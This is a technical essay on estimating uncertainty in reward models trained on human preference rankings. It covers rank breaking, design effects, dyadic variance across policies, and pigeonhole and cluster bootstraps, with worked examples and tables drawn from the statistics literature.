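Ranking several responses at once yields more preference labels than comparing two. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses implies a choice for each of its K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 preference labels. (Annotators could also declare ties, and the developers dropped the tied pairs.)

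When the developers shuffled all the pairs into one data set, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because each response appeared in up to K − 1 separate updates. They therefore kept all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses, so the network had to process each response only once. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. Lambert describes this grouping as typical practice.

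Grouping solves the overfitting problem but does not correct the intervals, because the pairs contain the same information whatever order training uses them in. An interval computed as if rows were independent still counts a ranking of nine responses as 36 independent comparisons.

Computing the standard error from the averaged loss would instead make it too large, because averaging gives a whole ranking the curvature of a single comparison. A ranking of nine responses carries more information than one independent comparison but less than 36.

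### How much a ranking is worth

Suppose the K responses are equally good, so every order is equally likely. Pick one response and let W be the number of rivals it beats. It is equally likely to finish in any place, so W takes each value from 0 to K − 1 with the same probability, and its variance is (K² − 1)/12. If its K − 1 comparisons were independent coin flips, the variance would be (K − 1)/4. Dividing the first by the second gives the design effect:

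((K² − 1)/12) / ((K − 1)/4) = (K + 1)/3.

The row-independent standard error is too small by a factor of the square root of this, which is 1.29 for K = 4 responses and 1.83 for K = 9. For K = 2 the factor is 1, as it should be.

The correlation comes from the consistency of a ranking, not from anyone's taste. If response a beats b, it probably ranks high, so it is more likely to beat c as well. The chance that a beats both b and c is 1/3, compared with 1/4 if the comparisons were independent, so the correlation between the two outcomes is 1/3. Putting ρ = 1/3 and n = K − 1 into the design effect formula gives 1 + (K − 2)/3, which is (K + 1)/3 again.

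The same factor applies to the weights of a reward model. The score contributions from one ranking add up to Σ φⱼ(Wⱼ − (K − 1)/2), where φⱼ holds the features of response j and Wⱼ counts its wins. The total number of wins is fixed, both in a ranking and in independent comparisons, so in both cases the covariance between any two win counts is −1/(K − 1) times their variance. The covariance matrix of the win counts in a ranking is therefore (K + 1)/3 times what it would be if the comparisons were independent. If different rankings are independent of each other, the variance of every weight and every reward difference is multiplied by the same factor.

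When the responses differ in quality, the correlation changes. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings: the annotator picks the best response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward, then picks the best of the remainder in the same way, and so on. Under this model, the correlation between "a beats b" and "a beats c" is

√(e^(r_b) × e^(r_c)) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b) + e^(r_c)).

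It is near zero if a is far better than both rivals and near 1/2 if a is far worse than two evenly matched rivals. For real rankings, (K + 1)/3 is therefore a guide to the size of the problem, not a reliable correction. Summing the score contributions within each ranking and then squaring the sums works in either case.

### When using every pair gives the right answer

Treating dependent pairs as independent can make intervals too narrow. It would be worse if the estimate also converged to the wrong value. Papers on "rank breaking", the practice of splitting rankings into pairs, seem at first to reach conflicting conclusions about whether this happens.

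Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, study m users who each rank k of n items under the Plackett-Luce model. They split each ranking into all its pairs and fit the pairs as if they were independent. They prove that, when items are assigned at random, the squared error is within a logarithmic factor of the theoretical minimum. The bound depends on mk, the total number of places in all the rankings, rather than on the number of pairs, which is (k − 1)/2 times as large. This agrees with the calculation above that most of the extra pairs add little.

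Hajek and colleagues also consider splitting each ranking into disjoint pairs, so that no response appears twice. Under the Plackett-Luce model, these pairs are independent. The error shrinks at the same rate as before, but it can be larger by a large constant factor. In their simulation with 1,024 equally good items, splitting full rankings into disjoint pairs roughly quadrupled the mean squared error.

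For a reward that is linear in features, Zhu and colleagues compare splitting each ranking into all its pairs with fitting the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the whole ranking. Both estimates converge to the true weights, and the ranking likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. (Their finite-sample bounds favour splitting, but they suspect that their analysis of the ranking likelihood is loose.) The theorem does not give the size of the difference in variance, but for equally good responses it can be calculated exactly from the information in the Plackett-Luce model. The table expresses it as the number of independent comparisons that one ranking is worth.

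| Responses ranked | Pairs | Worth as disjoint pairs | Worth when split into all pairs | Worth under the ranking likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 15 | 3 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 36 | 4 | 10.8 | 12.3 |

Splitting a ranking into all pairs loses little precision, about 6% of the information for four responses and 12% for nine. The loss approaches 25% for very long rankings. Another advantage of the ranking likelihood is that its ordinary standard error already allows for the correlation within a ranking if the Plackett-Luce model is right.

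In the table, a ranking of nine responses carries three times as much information as a ranking of four, but averaging the loss within each prompt gives them equal weight. With equal numbers of the two, the variance is then a third larger than under the best weighting. Hajek and colleagues weight each pair from a ranking of k responses by 1/(k − 1), which brings the variance within 2% of the best. Equal weights may still be better if the aim is an average over prompts and rewards differ between prompts.

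Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, agree that using every available pair with equal weight works for complete rankings. Their finding that the method is inconsistent, which appears to contradict the results above, applies to partial orders, in which annotators reveal only some of their ranking. Inconsistent means that the error stays above some positive value however much data arrives.

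Khetan and Oh describe the condition that separates the two cases, which comes from earlier work by Azari Soufiani and coauthors. If the fit compares the response at a given rank with any lower-ranked response, it must include the comparisons with all lower-ranked responses and weight them equally. Splitting a complete ranking into all its pairs satisfies this condition.

Keeping only the best and worst response from each ranking can bias the learned rewards. Suppose responses a, b and c have e^r equal to 2, 1 and 1, so the true difference in reward between a and b is log 2 = 0.69. The chance that a comes first and b last is 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the chance that b comes first and a last is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. In the rankings where a and b are the extremes, a therefore wins three times as often as b, and the fitted difference converges to log 3 = 1.10. The bias arises because a response must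 also beat c to come first, so the selection favours whichever of a and b is stronger against c.

Ties in InstructGPT's data raise a similar difficulty. If an annotator ranks a first, ties b with c and ranks d last, the fit includes the comparison of b with d but leaves out the comparison of b with c. We can't use Khetan and Oh's theory to judge how much this matters, because it assumes that the places an annotator will report are fixed in advance. InstructGPT's annotators chose when to declare a tie, which introduces a bias that no variance formula would correct.

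### What a policy's habits add

Each ranking comes from one annotator and covers one prompt, so clustering by either accounts for the correlation among its comparisons. Neither fully accounts for the correlation from a shared policy, because that policy's responses appear across many annotators and prompts.

Suppose policy P's responses are full of bullet points. If Ann especially likes them, her taste affects every row in which she judges P, and clustering by annotator accounts for the resulting correlation. But if people in general like bullet points, and the reward model has no feature for them, P will do better than predicted both when Ann judges it and when Ben judges it on another prompt. Ann's row and Ben's row are then correlated, even though they share only the policy.

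A constructed example shows how large the effect can be. Six policies each write responses of a fixed length, and these lengths have a standard deviation of 1 unit across policies. The policies also differ in a quality that the features miss, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log-odds scale and is unrelated to length in the wider population of policies. The study has 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over the 15 pairs of policies, and choice probabilities are near 50%.

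If the rows are treated as independent, the standard error of the weight on length is 0.014. But among any six policies, the better ones will by chance write somewhat longer or shorter responses than the others, and the fit will attribute the difference in quality to length. The resulting error is the slope of a regression of six qualities on six lengths, which has a standard deviation of 0.3/√5 = 0.13, more than nine times the standard error above. More comparisons among the same six policies would not reduce this error, but using sixty policies with the same spread of lengths would reduce it to 0.04.

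Some designs avoid part of the problem. When both responses come from the same policy, the missing quality is the same for both and cancels. A developer can also fit a separate constant for each policy and discard the constants afterwards, so that the weight on length comes only from differences in length within a policy. The weight can't be estimated this way in the example, because each policy always writes to the same length. Neither design helps if the value of length differs between policies, for instance because one policy's extra words add information and another's repeat what it has already written.

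### Ranking known policies and scoring new ones

Whether an interval should include variation from the draw of policies depends on the claim. A leaderboard estimates a separate rating for each policy and treats the set of policies as fixed. Its intervals should therefore allow for new samples of annotators and prompts, but not of policies.

However, if P beats Q by more than their ratings imply but loses to R despite being rated higher, P's rating depends on which rivals it met. This matters if the rating is meant to predict how P will fare against later models, but not if it is only used to rank a fixed set.

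Developers use a reward model to train a policy that did not exist when annotators made the comparisons, and that policy keeps changing during training. The policies in the data are therefore a sample, usually a small one, and the uncertainty interval should reflect how much the estimate could change with a different sample of policies.

Even a correct interval of this kind covers only new policies that resemble the old ones. Training pushes a policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including things it scores too highly, so the resulting policy is not a random draw. Zhu and colleagues mention a result by Gao and coauthors in which the true reward rose and then fell as a policy was optimised against a learned reward. Sampling error in the choice of policies is only part of that problem.

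### Summing over shared policies

Social scientists have long had data on pairs, such as trade between two countries, in which every row about France may be correlated with every other row about France. They call each pair a dyad. Fafchamps and Gubert proposed a variance estimate for such data in 2007. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, proved that a very similar one converges to the right value in linear regression, and gave a version for logistic regression. With policies as the units, it is

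V_policy = H⁻¹ (Σ sᵢsⱼᵀ, over all rows i and j that have a policy in common) H⁻¹.

This is the same sandwich used for annotators and prompts, but with a different rule for which products to include. The middle term can be computed by summing the score contributions of all rows in which a policy appears, on either side, squaring that sum, and adding up the squares for all policies. This counts the product of two rows twice if both compare P with Q, once under P and once under Q. Subtracting the squared sum for each pair of policies removes the duplicates.

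Clustering by first policy and by second policy, as one would by annotator and by prompt, misses some of the dependence between comparisons that share a policy. If one row compares P with Q and another compares R with P, both involve P, but their first policies differ and so do their second policies, so this method treats the rows as unrelated. Tabord-Meehan (2015), in *Inference with Dyadic Data*, notes that many applied papers use it anyway, and credits Cameron and Miller with pointing out the problem.

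Aronow and colleagues applied the dyadic variance to a study of military disputes. The model is a logistic regression on 39,988 yearly observations of 1,178 pairs of states, drawn from 146 states. For the coefficient on alliances, the standard error was 0.069 treating all rows as independent, 0.175 with clustering by pair of states, and 0.265 with the dyadic formula. The coefficient on shared membership of international organisations was −0.011. Its standard error rose from 0.002 to 0.008, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The size of the increase may not carry over to preference labels, but the comparison shows that clustering by pairing, such as all rows of P against Q, can leave out a large part of the correlation.

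The estimate improves as the number of units grows, and collecting more rows on the same units doesn't make up for having too few. In simulations with 20 to 150 units, Aronow and colleagues found the estimate reliable from about 50 to 100 units. Few preference data sets include close to that many policies.

The accuracy of the usual normal interval also depends on how evenly the comparisons are spread across units. Tabord-Meehan proves that the interval becomes accurate when either no unit appears in more than a fixed number of pairings or every unit is paired with at least a fixed fraction of the others. Both results also place conditions on the variance. The results do not cover designs in which most units have a few partners and a handful have very many, and in his simulations the normal approximation was inadequate for such a design.

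Preference studies often compare every model with one baseline. The InstructGPT paper's evaluations, for example, report each model's win rate against the same 175-billion-parameter supervised model. If a reward model's training data had that design, any two rows would share the baseline, and the middle term would be the square of the sum of all score contributions. That sum is zero at the fitted weights, so the estimated variance would also be zero.

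The formula also assumes that different policies are unrelated. Aronow and colleagues warn that the standard errors will be too small if a shock to one unit reaches another through a third. Two checkpoints of the same model are clearly related, since they share most of their behavior. Such pairs are common when responses are collected from the current family of models, a practice Lambert describes. Treating the whole family as one unit would be safer, but it leaves even fewer units.

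To allow for annotators and prompts as well, one can include the product of any two rows that share an annotator, a prompt or a policy. The proofs for dyadic data do not cover this extension, because they assume that rows without a common unit (here, a policy) are independent or uncorrelated. Two rows by the same annotator about four different policies violate that assumption.

### Why four policies are too few

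The zero in the baseline design is an extreme case of a problem that arises when there are few policies. The score contributions sum to zero at the fitted weights, so their products over all pairs of rows also sum to zero. The dyadic formula keeps only the products for pairs that share a policy. With few policies, most pairs do, so the sum of the kept products is close to zero whatever the true variance is.

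With three policies, any two pairings have a policy in common, so the estimate is exactly zero. With four, there are six pairings, and each has one counterpart with which it shares nothing. For a single feature, let D_PQ be the sum of the score contributions in rows comparing P with Q. The total of all six sums is zero, so the middle term equals

−2(D_PQ × D_RS + D_PR × D_QS + D_PS × D_QR).

The estimate depends entirely on rows with no common policy, although it is meant to measure how rows with a common policy vary together. It can also be negative. If D_PQ and D_RS are both 1, D_PR and D_QS are both −1, and the other two are zero, the middle term is −4.

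Its average can be worked out for a balanced study with one feature, in which all G policies meet equally often and every pairing carries the same information. Fitting the weight subtracts an equal part of the total from each pairing's sum. As a result, the estimate averages only a fraction of the true variance:

(G − 2)(G − 3) / (G(G − 1)).

This is also the chance that two pairings drawn at random, with replacement, have no policy in common.

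| Policies | Pairings | Average estimate as a share of the true variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 17% |
| 6 | 15 | 40% |
| 10 | 45 | 62% |
| 21 | 210 | 81% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 92% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 96% |

MultiPref has six policies and PRISM has 21, although neither is balanced in this sense. The figures for 50 and 100 are consistent with the range in which Aronow and colleagues found the estimate reliable.

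Dividing by the share in the table would make the variance estimate correct on average. The correction is modest with 21 policies, but with four it multiplies the estimate by six, and that estimate rests on three products. Even in a favourable case, where normally distributed policy effects are the only source of error, the uncorrected 95% interval for four policies covers the true value about 52% of the time. Multiplying the variance by six and replacing 1.96 with 3.18, the value from a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, would restore 95% coverage in that case. It would not do so in general, because other noise can make the variance estimate negative, and multiplying a negative estimate does not produce a usable interval.

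With so few policies, it is more informative to refit the reward model without each policy in turn and report all the resulting weights. If the weight on length is 0.3 with all four policies but close to zero without P, the estimate depends largely on comparisons involving P, which a standard error would not show. The InstructGPT paper ran a similar test for annotators, dividing them into five groups, training on four and measuring accuracy on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for annotators whose labels were in the training set and 69.6% for the others. The same test with policies in place of annotators would directly measure a reward model's accuracy on a policy left out of its training data.

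### Evidence from summarisation

Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries have faced the same question. They use metrics such as ROUGE, which scores a summary by its overlap with human-written summaries. They judge a metric by how well its scores for different summarisation systems correlate with human scores. A reward model scores policies much as these metrics score summarisation systems.

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) compared three ways of calculating a confidence interval for that correlation. Each repeatedly samples the original study with replacement and recalculates the correlation for each sample. The first resamples only the input documents, the second resamples only the systems, and the third resamples both, as the pigeonhole bootstrap does with annotators and prompts.

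To test the intervals, Deutsch and colleagues randomly split both the systems and the inputs into halves. They computed an interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of three data sets. The table gives the results for a metric called QAEval. The data sets are named after the people or the conference that produced them.

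| Data set | Systems | Inputs | Resampling inputs | Resampling systems | Resampling both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC 2008 | 58 | 48 | 58% | 76% | 82% |
| Bhandari | 25 | 100 | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| Fabbri | 16 | 100 | 70% | 81% | 98% |

Deutsch and colleagues compare these figures with 95%, which is too high a target because the correlation in the other half is also an estimate with sampling error. If the two halves give independent, normally distributed estimates with equal variance, a correct 95% interval around one will contain the other only about 83% of the time. By this standard, resampling both systems and inputs gave intervals that were about right for TAC 2008 and too wide for the other two. Resampling systems alone gave intervals that were only slightly too narrow, while resampling inputs alone gave intervals that were much too narrow in every case. This strengthens their conclusion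 that more of the variance came from the systems than from the inputs.

Resampling both systems and inputs gave wide intervals. For one version of ROUGE, the interval for the rank correlation with human judgement ran from 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC 2008, which has 58 systems. On the Fabbri data, which has 16 systems, it ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric might order from 9% to 54% of pairs of systems differently from people. The data sets differ in other ways too, so the number of systems may not explain the whole difference in width. But the Fabbri data had twice as many inputs, and that did not make up for having fewer systems. A developer who checks a reward model against human rankings of six policies should therefore expect adding policies to narrow the interval more than adding prompts would.

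## Resampling annotators and prompts together

Deutsch and colleagues resampled summarisation systems and inputs together because a new study would use different ones. The same reasoning applies to annotators and prompts. Resampling estimates variance by computation instead of a formula. A researcher draws many artificial data sets from the real one, refits the reward model to each, and measures how much the estimates vary. The result depends on the unit drawn, and drawing individual rows, the usual choice, gives the wrong variance for clustered preference labels.

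### Drawing rows and drawing annotators

The ordinary bootstrap has three steps:

1. Draw N rows at random from the N rows in the data, putting each row back before the next draw.
2. Refit the model to the drawn rows and record the estimate.
3. Repeat both steps B times. The standard deviation of the B estimates is the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval.

If Ann gave 250 labels, each resample contains 250 draws from her rows, give or take 16. Her taste for long answers therefore has nearly the same influence in every resample, whereas a new study might not include her. To first order, the variance of the resampled weights is H⁻¹(Σ sᵢsᵢᵀ)H⁻¹, the sandwich with each row as its own cluster, which is close to H⁻¹ when the Bradley-Terry model is right. For the policy that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons, the row bootstrap again gives a standard error of about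 0.065, whether the labels came from a thousand annotators or from one. Raising B makes the estimate of this standard error more precise but doesn't account for the dependence among one annotator's labels.

The one-way cluster bootstrap resamples annotators instead of individual rows. With A annotators, it draws A of them with replacement and includes all of an annotator's rows each time that annotator is drawn. Some resamples therefore leave out Ann's taste and others count it twice, and the variance of the estimates across resamples is close to V_annotator.

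McCullagh, in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, compared six schemes for data in equal clusters and found that resampling clusters and then the rows within each drawn cluster makes the variance of a mean too large. Drawing whole annotators already reproduces the row noise, so resampling their rows adds it a second time. If annotators do not differ, the variance comes out about double. Keeping every annotator and resampling only their rows makes the variance too small, because it leaves out the differences between people. Drawing whole clusters gave the best result for the mean. With A annotators, the variance it gives is (A − 1)/A times the correct value, or 2.5% too small when A is 40.

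### The pigeonhole bootstrap by hand

Drawing annotators still treats the prompts as fixed. The pigeonhole bootstrap, whose name comes from a sampling model by Cornfield and Tukey, draws both:

1. Draw A annotators with replacement from the A in the data.
2. Independently, draw as many prompts as the data contain, also with replacement.
3. Keep each row as many times as its annotator was drawn multiplied by the number of times its prompt was drawn.
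4. Refit the model, record the estimate, and repeat from the first step.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem compare policy P with policy Q on four prompts (recipe, president, code and poem). A label of 1 means the annotator chose P's response. Ben skipped the poem and Cem skipped the coding question, so there are ten labels, and P wins six of them. One draw of three annotators with replacement gives Ann, Cem and Ann, and one draw of four prompts with replacement gives recipe, president, code and recipe.

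| | President (drawn once) | Recipe (twice) | Poem (never) | Code (once) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (drawn twice) | 1, two copies | 0, four copies | 1, no copies | 1, two copies |
| Ben (never) | 1, no copies | 0, no copies | no label | 0, no copies |
| Cem (once) | 0, one copy | 1, two copies | 1, no copies | no label |

The resample has 11 rows. P wins four of Ann's eight and two of Cem's three, so its win rate is 6/11, or 0.55, compared with 0.60 in the original data. The fitted difference in rating falls from log(6/4) = 0.41 to log(6/5) = 0.18. The spread of this difference across many draws is its standard error. The number of rows varies between draws and averages ten.

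The procedure uses only labels that were collected. Cem has no label for the coding question, so drawing both Cem and that question adds no label to the resample. The procedure also requires no model of how annotators and prompts differ, and it keeps pairs split from one ranking together without special handling.

### What the two bootstraps estimate

In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) derived the bias of both methods for the simplest estimate, an average over all rows. He assumes that each value is the sum of a constant, an annotator effect with variance σ_a², a prompt effect with variance σ_p², and noise with variance σ_e². He also assumes that the effects are uncorrelated and that the pattern of who labelled what is fixed.

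How often annotators recur enters through one number. Let n_a be the number of labels from annotator a. Then

ν_a = Σ n_a² / N

is the number of labels by the same annotator, counting the row itself, averaged over rows. If everyone gives 250 labels, ν_a is 250. If a few people do most of the work, it is much larger than the average per person. Define ν_p for prompts in the same way. The true variance of the average is

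(ν_a σ_a² + ν_p σ_p² + σ_e²) / N.

The row bootstrap estimates, on average,

[(1 − ν_a/N) σ_a² + (1 − ν_p/N) σ_p² + (1 − 1/N) σ_e²] / N.

(Owen's original formula lacks the 1 − 1/N in the last term. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, corrected it, though with thousands of rows it makes no difference.) The noise is right, but the annotator effect counts once when it should count ν_a times. The pigeonhole bootstrap estimates approximately

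[(ν_a + 2) σ_a² + (ν_p + 2) σ_p² + 3σ_e²] / N,

provided no single annotator or prompt accounts for a large share of the rows.

The extra terms arise because the bootstrap multiplies two random counts. The number of times it draws an annotator has mean 1 and variance about 1, so its mean square is 2. The same holds for a prompt. A row's number of copies is the product of these two counts, so it has mean 1, mean square 2 × 2 = 4 and variance 3. In the row bootstrap this variance is 1, which is the correct multiplier for the noise in a single row. For an annotator with n labels, the total number of copies has variance 2(n² + n) − n² = n² + 2n, whereas the multiplier for the annotator's effect in the true variance is n².

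The data Netflix released for its prize competition show how large ν can be. They contain 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 customers. The average customer gave 209 ratings, but ν is about 646 for customers because some gave thousands. The average film received about 5,650 ratings, and ν is about 56,200 for films. Even if differences between films accounted for only 1% of the variance of a rating, the true variance of the overall average would be more than 560 times the row bootstrap's estimate.

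Owen used the data to test a very small effect, the gap of 0.0206 between average ratings on Sundays (3.616) and Tuesdays (3.596). Over ten pigeonhole resamples, the average gap was 8.16 times its standard deviation, so the standard deviation was near 0.0026. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one star, treating the rows as independent would give a standard deviation of about 0.0004 for the gap. The gap was still statistically significant after allowing for the 21 pairs of days that Owen could have compared. The resampled averages for single days were noticeably biased, because each is a ratio whose denominator also varies, but the bias almost cancelled in the difference between days. This is useful for reward models, which also estimate differences.

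### When the overstatement matters

Owen also gives the exact variance of the resampled average, before taking expectations. In the notation of cluster-robust variance, and ignoring factors close to 1, it is

V_annotator + V_prompt + V_both.

The two-way formula subtracts V_both, while the pigeonhole bootstrap in effect adds it. The bootstrap variance therefore cannot be negative, but it is too large by 2V_both. When each annotator judges a prompt once, V_both is the row-independent variance, up to errors in the model. The pigeonhole standard error is then too large by a factor of √(1 + 2/D), where D is the design effect. This factor is 1.73 when D = 1 and 1.05 when D = 20.

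Applied to the constructed study of the weight on length, the rule gives these standard errors:

| Design | Labels per annotator | Labels per prompt | Row bootstrap | True value | Pigeonhole bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rows, 40 annotators | 250 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.053 | 0.060 |
| 100,000 rows, same 40 annotators | 2,500 | 50 | 0.006 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 rows, 400 annotators | 25 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

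The overstatement is 13% in the original study and about 2% in the larger one. It reaches 44% in the best of the three designs, where 400 people share the work, because little clustering is left to outweigh the tripled noise. The overstatement also differs between quantities estimated from the same data. The interval is nearly correct for a weight on which annotators disagree, because its design effect is large, but it may be far too wide for a weight on which they agree.

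The problem is worse when prompts have few labels. Resampling annotators and prompts together counts the prompt effect (ν_p + 2)/ν_p times, which is 1.008 for 250 labels per prompt, 1.4 for five, 2 for two and 3 for one. In the last case, drawing prompts is pointless, because if every prompt belongs to a single annotator, as in PRISM, drawing annotators also draws a fresh set of prompts. Owen and Eckles note that the common practice with such nested data is to resample only the outer level, which here is the annotators. The one-way cluster bootstrap then gives the right variance.

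Where prompts recur, a researcher can run both bootstraps and subtract twice the row-bootstrap variance from the pigeonhole variance. This recovers the two-way formula, which can produce a negative variance estimate. Owen suggests that a slightly too wide histogram may be preferable. This seems right for most reward estimates, since the row bootstrap's error has no upper limit, while the pigeonhole bootstrap's variance is at most about three times too large. But tripling the variance can hide a real difference between two policies, so computing the design effect is worthwhile before accepting a wide interval.

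### Why no resampling scheme is exactly right

McCullagh proved in 2000 that no resampling scheme gives a consistent estimate of the variance of an average over crossed rows and columns if it draws from the original values by a rule that does not depend on those values. The pigeonhole bootstrap is one such scheme.

The reason is connected with the negative variances of the two-way formula. When every annotator judges every prompt, only one quadratic function of the data treats all annotators alike and all prompts alike and equals the true variance on average. It contains a subtraction, so it is negative for some tables. The variance of resampled averages is also quadratic, but it is an average of squares and can't be negative, so it must be a different function and is biased for some populations. McCullagh also describes a conventional estimate that replaces any negative component with zero.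 It is positive, and he finds it satisfactory even when the annotator and prompt effects are small, but no resampling scheme of this type can reproduce it because it isn't quadratic.

Davezies and colleagues nevertheless prove that the pigeonhole bootstrap is asymptotically valid, both for averages and for nonlinear fits such as the Bradley-Terry model. Their theorem is compatible with McCullagh's. In their setting, ν_a and ν_p grow with the numbers of annotators and prompts. If either effect exists, its contribution eventually becomes much larger than the noise, so tripling the noise no longer matters. If neither exists, the estimate converges faster than the rate used to scale the error in the theorem. The theorem then holds trivially, but the interval remains 1.73 times too wide.

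Another method is to estimate the effect of each annotator and each prompt, then resample from the estimated effects and the residuals. Menzel (2017) shows in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* that this also triples the noise when there is no clustering. Each estimated effect is an average of noisy labels, so noise enters three times, through the annotator effects, the prompt effects and the residuals.

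### When the limit is not normal

Menzel mainly studies a harder case, in which annotators and prompts have no separate effects but do interact. Suppose P's answers to political questions lean left of Q's on half the prompts and right of them on the other half. Half the annotators are on the left and half on the right, and each always chooses the answer closer to their own side. Every annotator then picks P on half the prompts, and on every prompt half the annotators pick P. Two labels by the same person are uncorrelated, even though the annotator and the prompt together determine each choice.

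P's win rate in a sample now depends on the product of two imbalances. If 55% of the sampled annotators and 55% of the sampled prompts lean left, P wins 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5% of the comparisons. If either sample is balanced, P wins exactly half, however lopsided the other is. Each imbalance is approximately normal in a large study, but the product of two independent normal variables has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. It falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero 6.5% of the time, close to the 5% for a normal variable, but it falls more than four standard deviations from zero about 100 times as often.

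The variance estimate is a bigger problem than the shape. In this example, the two-way estimate does not approach a fixed value as the study grows. It converges to the true variance multiplied by Z₁² + Z₂² − 1, where Z₁ and Z₂ are the two standardised imbalances. This multiplier averages 1, as it should, but is negative in 39% of studies. The pigeonhole estimate's multiplier converges to Z₁² + Z₂² + 1, which is always positive but averages 3. Owen showed that his variance analysis still holds with such interactions, because they behave like noise that is uncorrelated between rows.

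Menzel proves that no procedure can estimate the distribution of the average uniformly well. Any given method is still inaccurate for some population, however large the study. He offers two bootstraps, both partly based on multiplying residuals by random numbers. One is consistent for each fixed population, and the other is uniformly consistent if one rules out dependence without correlation. Combining them gives intervals that are valid in every case but may be too wide.

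The extreme case should be unusual for preference labels, because people's choices contain plenty of ordinary noise, which is close to normal when averaged. If interactions shift the chance of choosing P by 0.125 in a typical cell, they account for about 0.016 of a total variance of 0.25. Contested topics on which people vote predictably by side are closer to Menzel's example, but an average win rate near 50% is a poor summary of those topics anyway.

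The maximum score estimator, which chooses the weights that predict the most choices correctly instead of those with the highest likelihood, does not have this difficulty. According to *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026), when the annotator and prompt effects vanish, it has the same limiting distribution as with independent cells.

### Random weights for large data sets

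Drawing and copying rows is awkward when the data are spread over many machines, so Owen and Eckles use random weights instead. Each annotator and each prompt gets an independent weight with mean 1 and variance 1, and each row's weight is the product of the two. The resulting variance estimate is almost the same as with the original pigeonhole bootstrap.

The weights can come from several distributions. Poisson weights imitate the counts of an ordinary bootstrap. "Double or nothing" weights, which are 0 or 2 with equal chance, give the most stable variance estimate, although the gain is small. Exponential weights give the least stable estimate of the three, but they are never zero, which is useful for reward models. A resample that drops many annotators may leave choices that a linear reward separates perfectly, and the fitted coefficients then diverge. Positive weights keep every annotator's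 choices, so they can't cause this problem unless the original data are already separable.

Owen and Eckles seed a random number generator with a scrambled version of each identifier, so every machine that processes one of Ann's rows generates the same weight for her without communicating with the others. A single pass over the data then yields many reweighted estimates. They applied this to the length of 18,134,419 Facebook comments, with weights for the commenter, the person who shared the link and the link itself. ν was about 26,855 for links and below 18 for both commenters and sharers. Comment length differed significantly between British and American users whichever factors Owen and Eckles weighted, but the intervals were much wider when they included links.

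The overstatement grows with the number of factors, r, because pure noise can be counted up to 2^r − 1 times, which is 3 times for two factors and 7 times for three. Each comparison involves two policies, so a scheme that weights annotators, prompts and policies multiplies four weights per row and can count the noise 15 times.

Resampling cannot correct a biased selection of labels, whether it uses draws or weights, because it treats which annotator judged which prompt as fixed. If annotators skip the questions they find difficult, those questions will be missing from every resample too.

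### Resampling a reward network

Davezies and colleagues point out that the pigeonhole bootstrap works the same way for any estimation procedure. In principle, a developer can therefore apply it to a complete reward network by training the network B times. The standard error from B runs has a relative error of about 1/√(2(B − 1)), which is 24% for ten runs, 10% for 50 and 5% for 200. A developer can still compute a 95% interval from ten runs by raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.26, the value from a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom.

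Full retraining also has a statistical drawback. A pigeonhole resample contains about 63% of the annotators and 63% of the prompts, so it includes only about 40% of the distinct rows, some repeated many times. A network trained on it has less varied data than the original network had and is more likely to memorise. Exponential weights on the loss keep every row, though a few rows still dominate each run.

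The serious alternative that needs the least compute is to freeze the representation. A developer computes the features of every response once and refits only the last layer for each resample, as a weighted logistic regression. Like the sandwich formula, this leaves out the uncertainty in the features. The problem is worse if the network learned its features from the same labels, because the features may already encode individual choices, and the refits will vary too little. Features from the language model before reward training, or from a network trained on other annotators and prompts, avoid this added problem.

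Refitting also becomes unstable when there are many features and few annotators. Sampling 40 annotators with replacement yields about 25 different people, too few to determine 4,096 weights in a way that reflects variation in taste. The usual remedy is a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. The resulting interval measures how much the shrunken estimate varies but does not account for the bias from the shrinkage.

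Another option is to start from the finished network and continue training briefly on the reweighted loss. This lets all the layers move and takes a fraction of the compute needed to train from scratch. But a network that has memorised its labels already fits every row, so reweighting barely changes it, and the spread comes out close to zero. Even without memorisation, a short run may stop well short of where training from scratch would end. A related shortcut trains one network with, say, 50 last layers side by side, each with its own set of annotator and prompt weights. This takes little more compute than one training run, but the 50 rewards share their features and so miss the same uncertainty as frozen features do.

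One-step updates avoid refitting altogether. With score contributions sᵢ and curvature H from the original fit, and row weights Wᵢ from the resample, the new weights are approximately

θ* = θ̂ + H⁻¹ Σ Wᵢsᵢ.

In the table of three annotators, the original fit predicts 0.6 for every row, so H is 10 × 0.24 = 2.4. A win contributes 0.4 and a loss −0.6. The resample has six wins and five losses, so the contributions sum to −0.6 and the update is −0.6/2.4 = −0.25. This moves the estimate from 0.41 to 0.16, compared with 0.18 from an exact refit.

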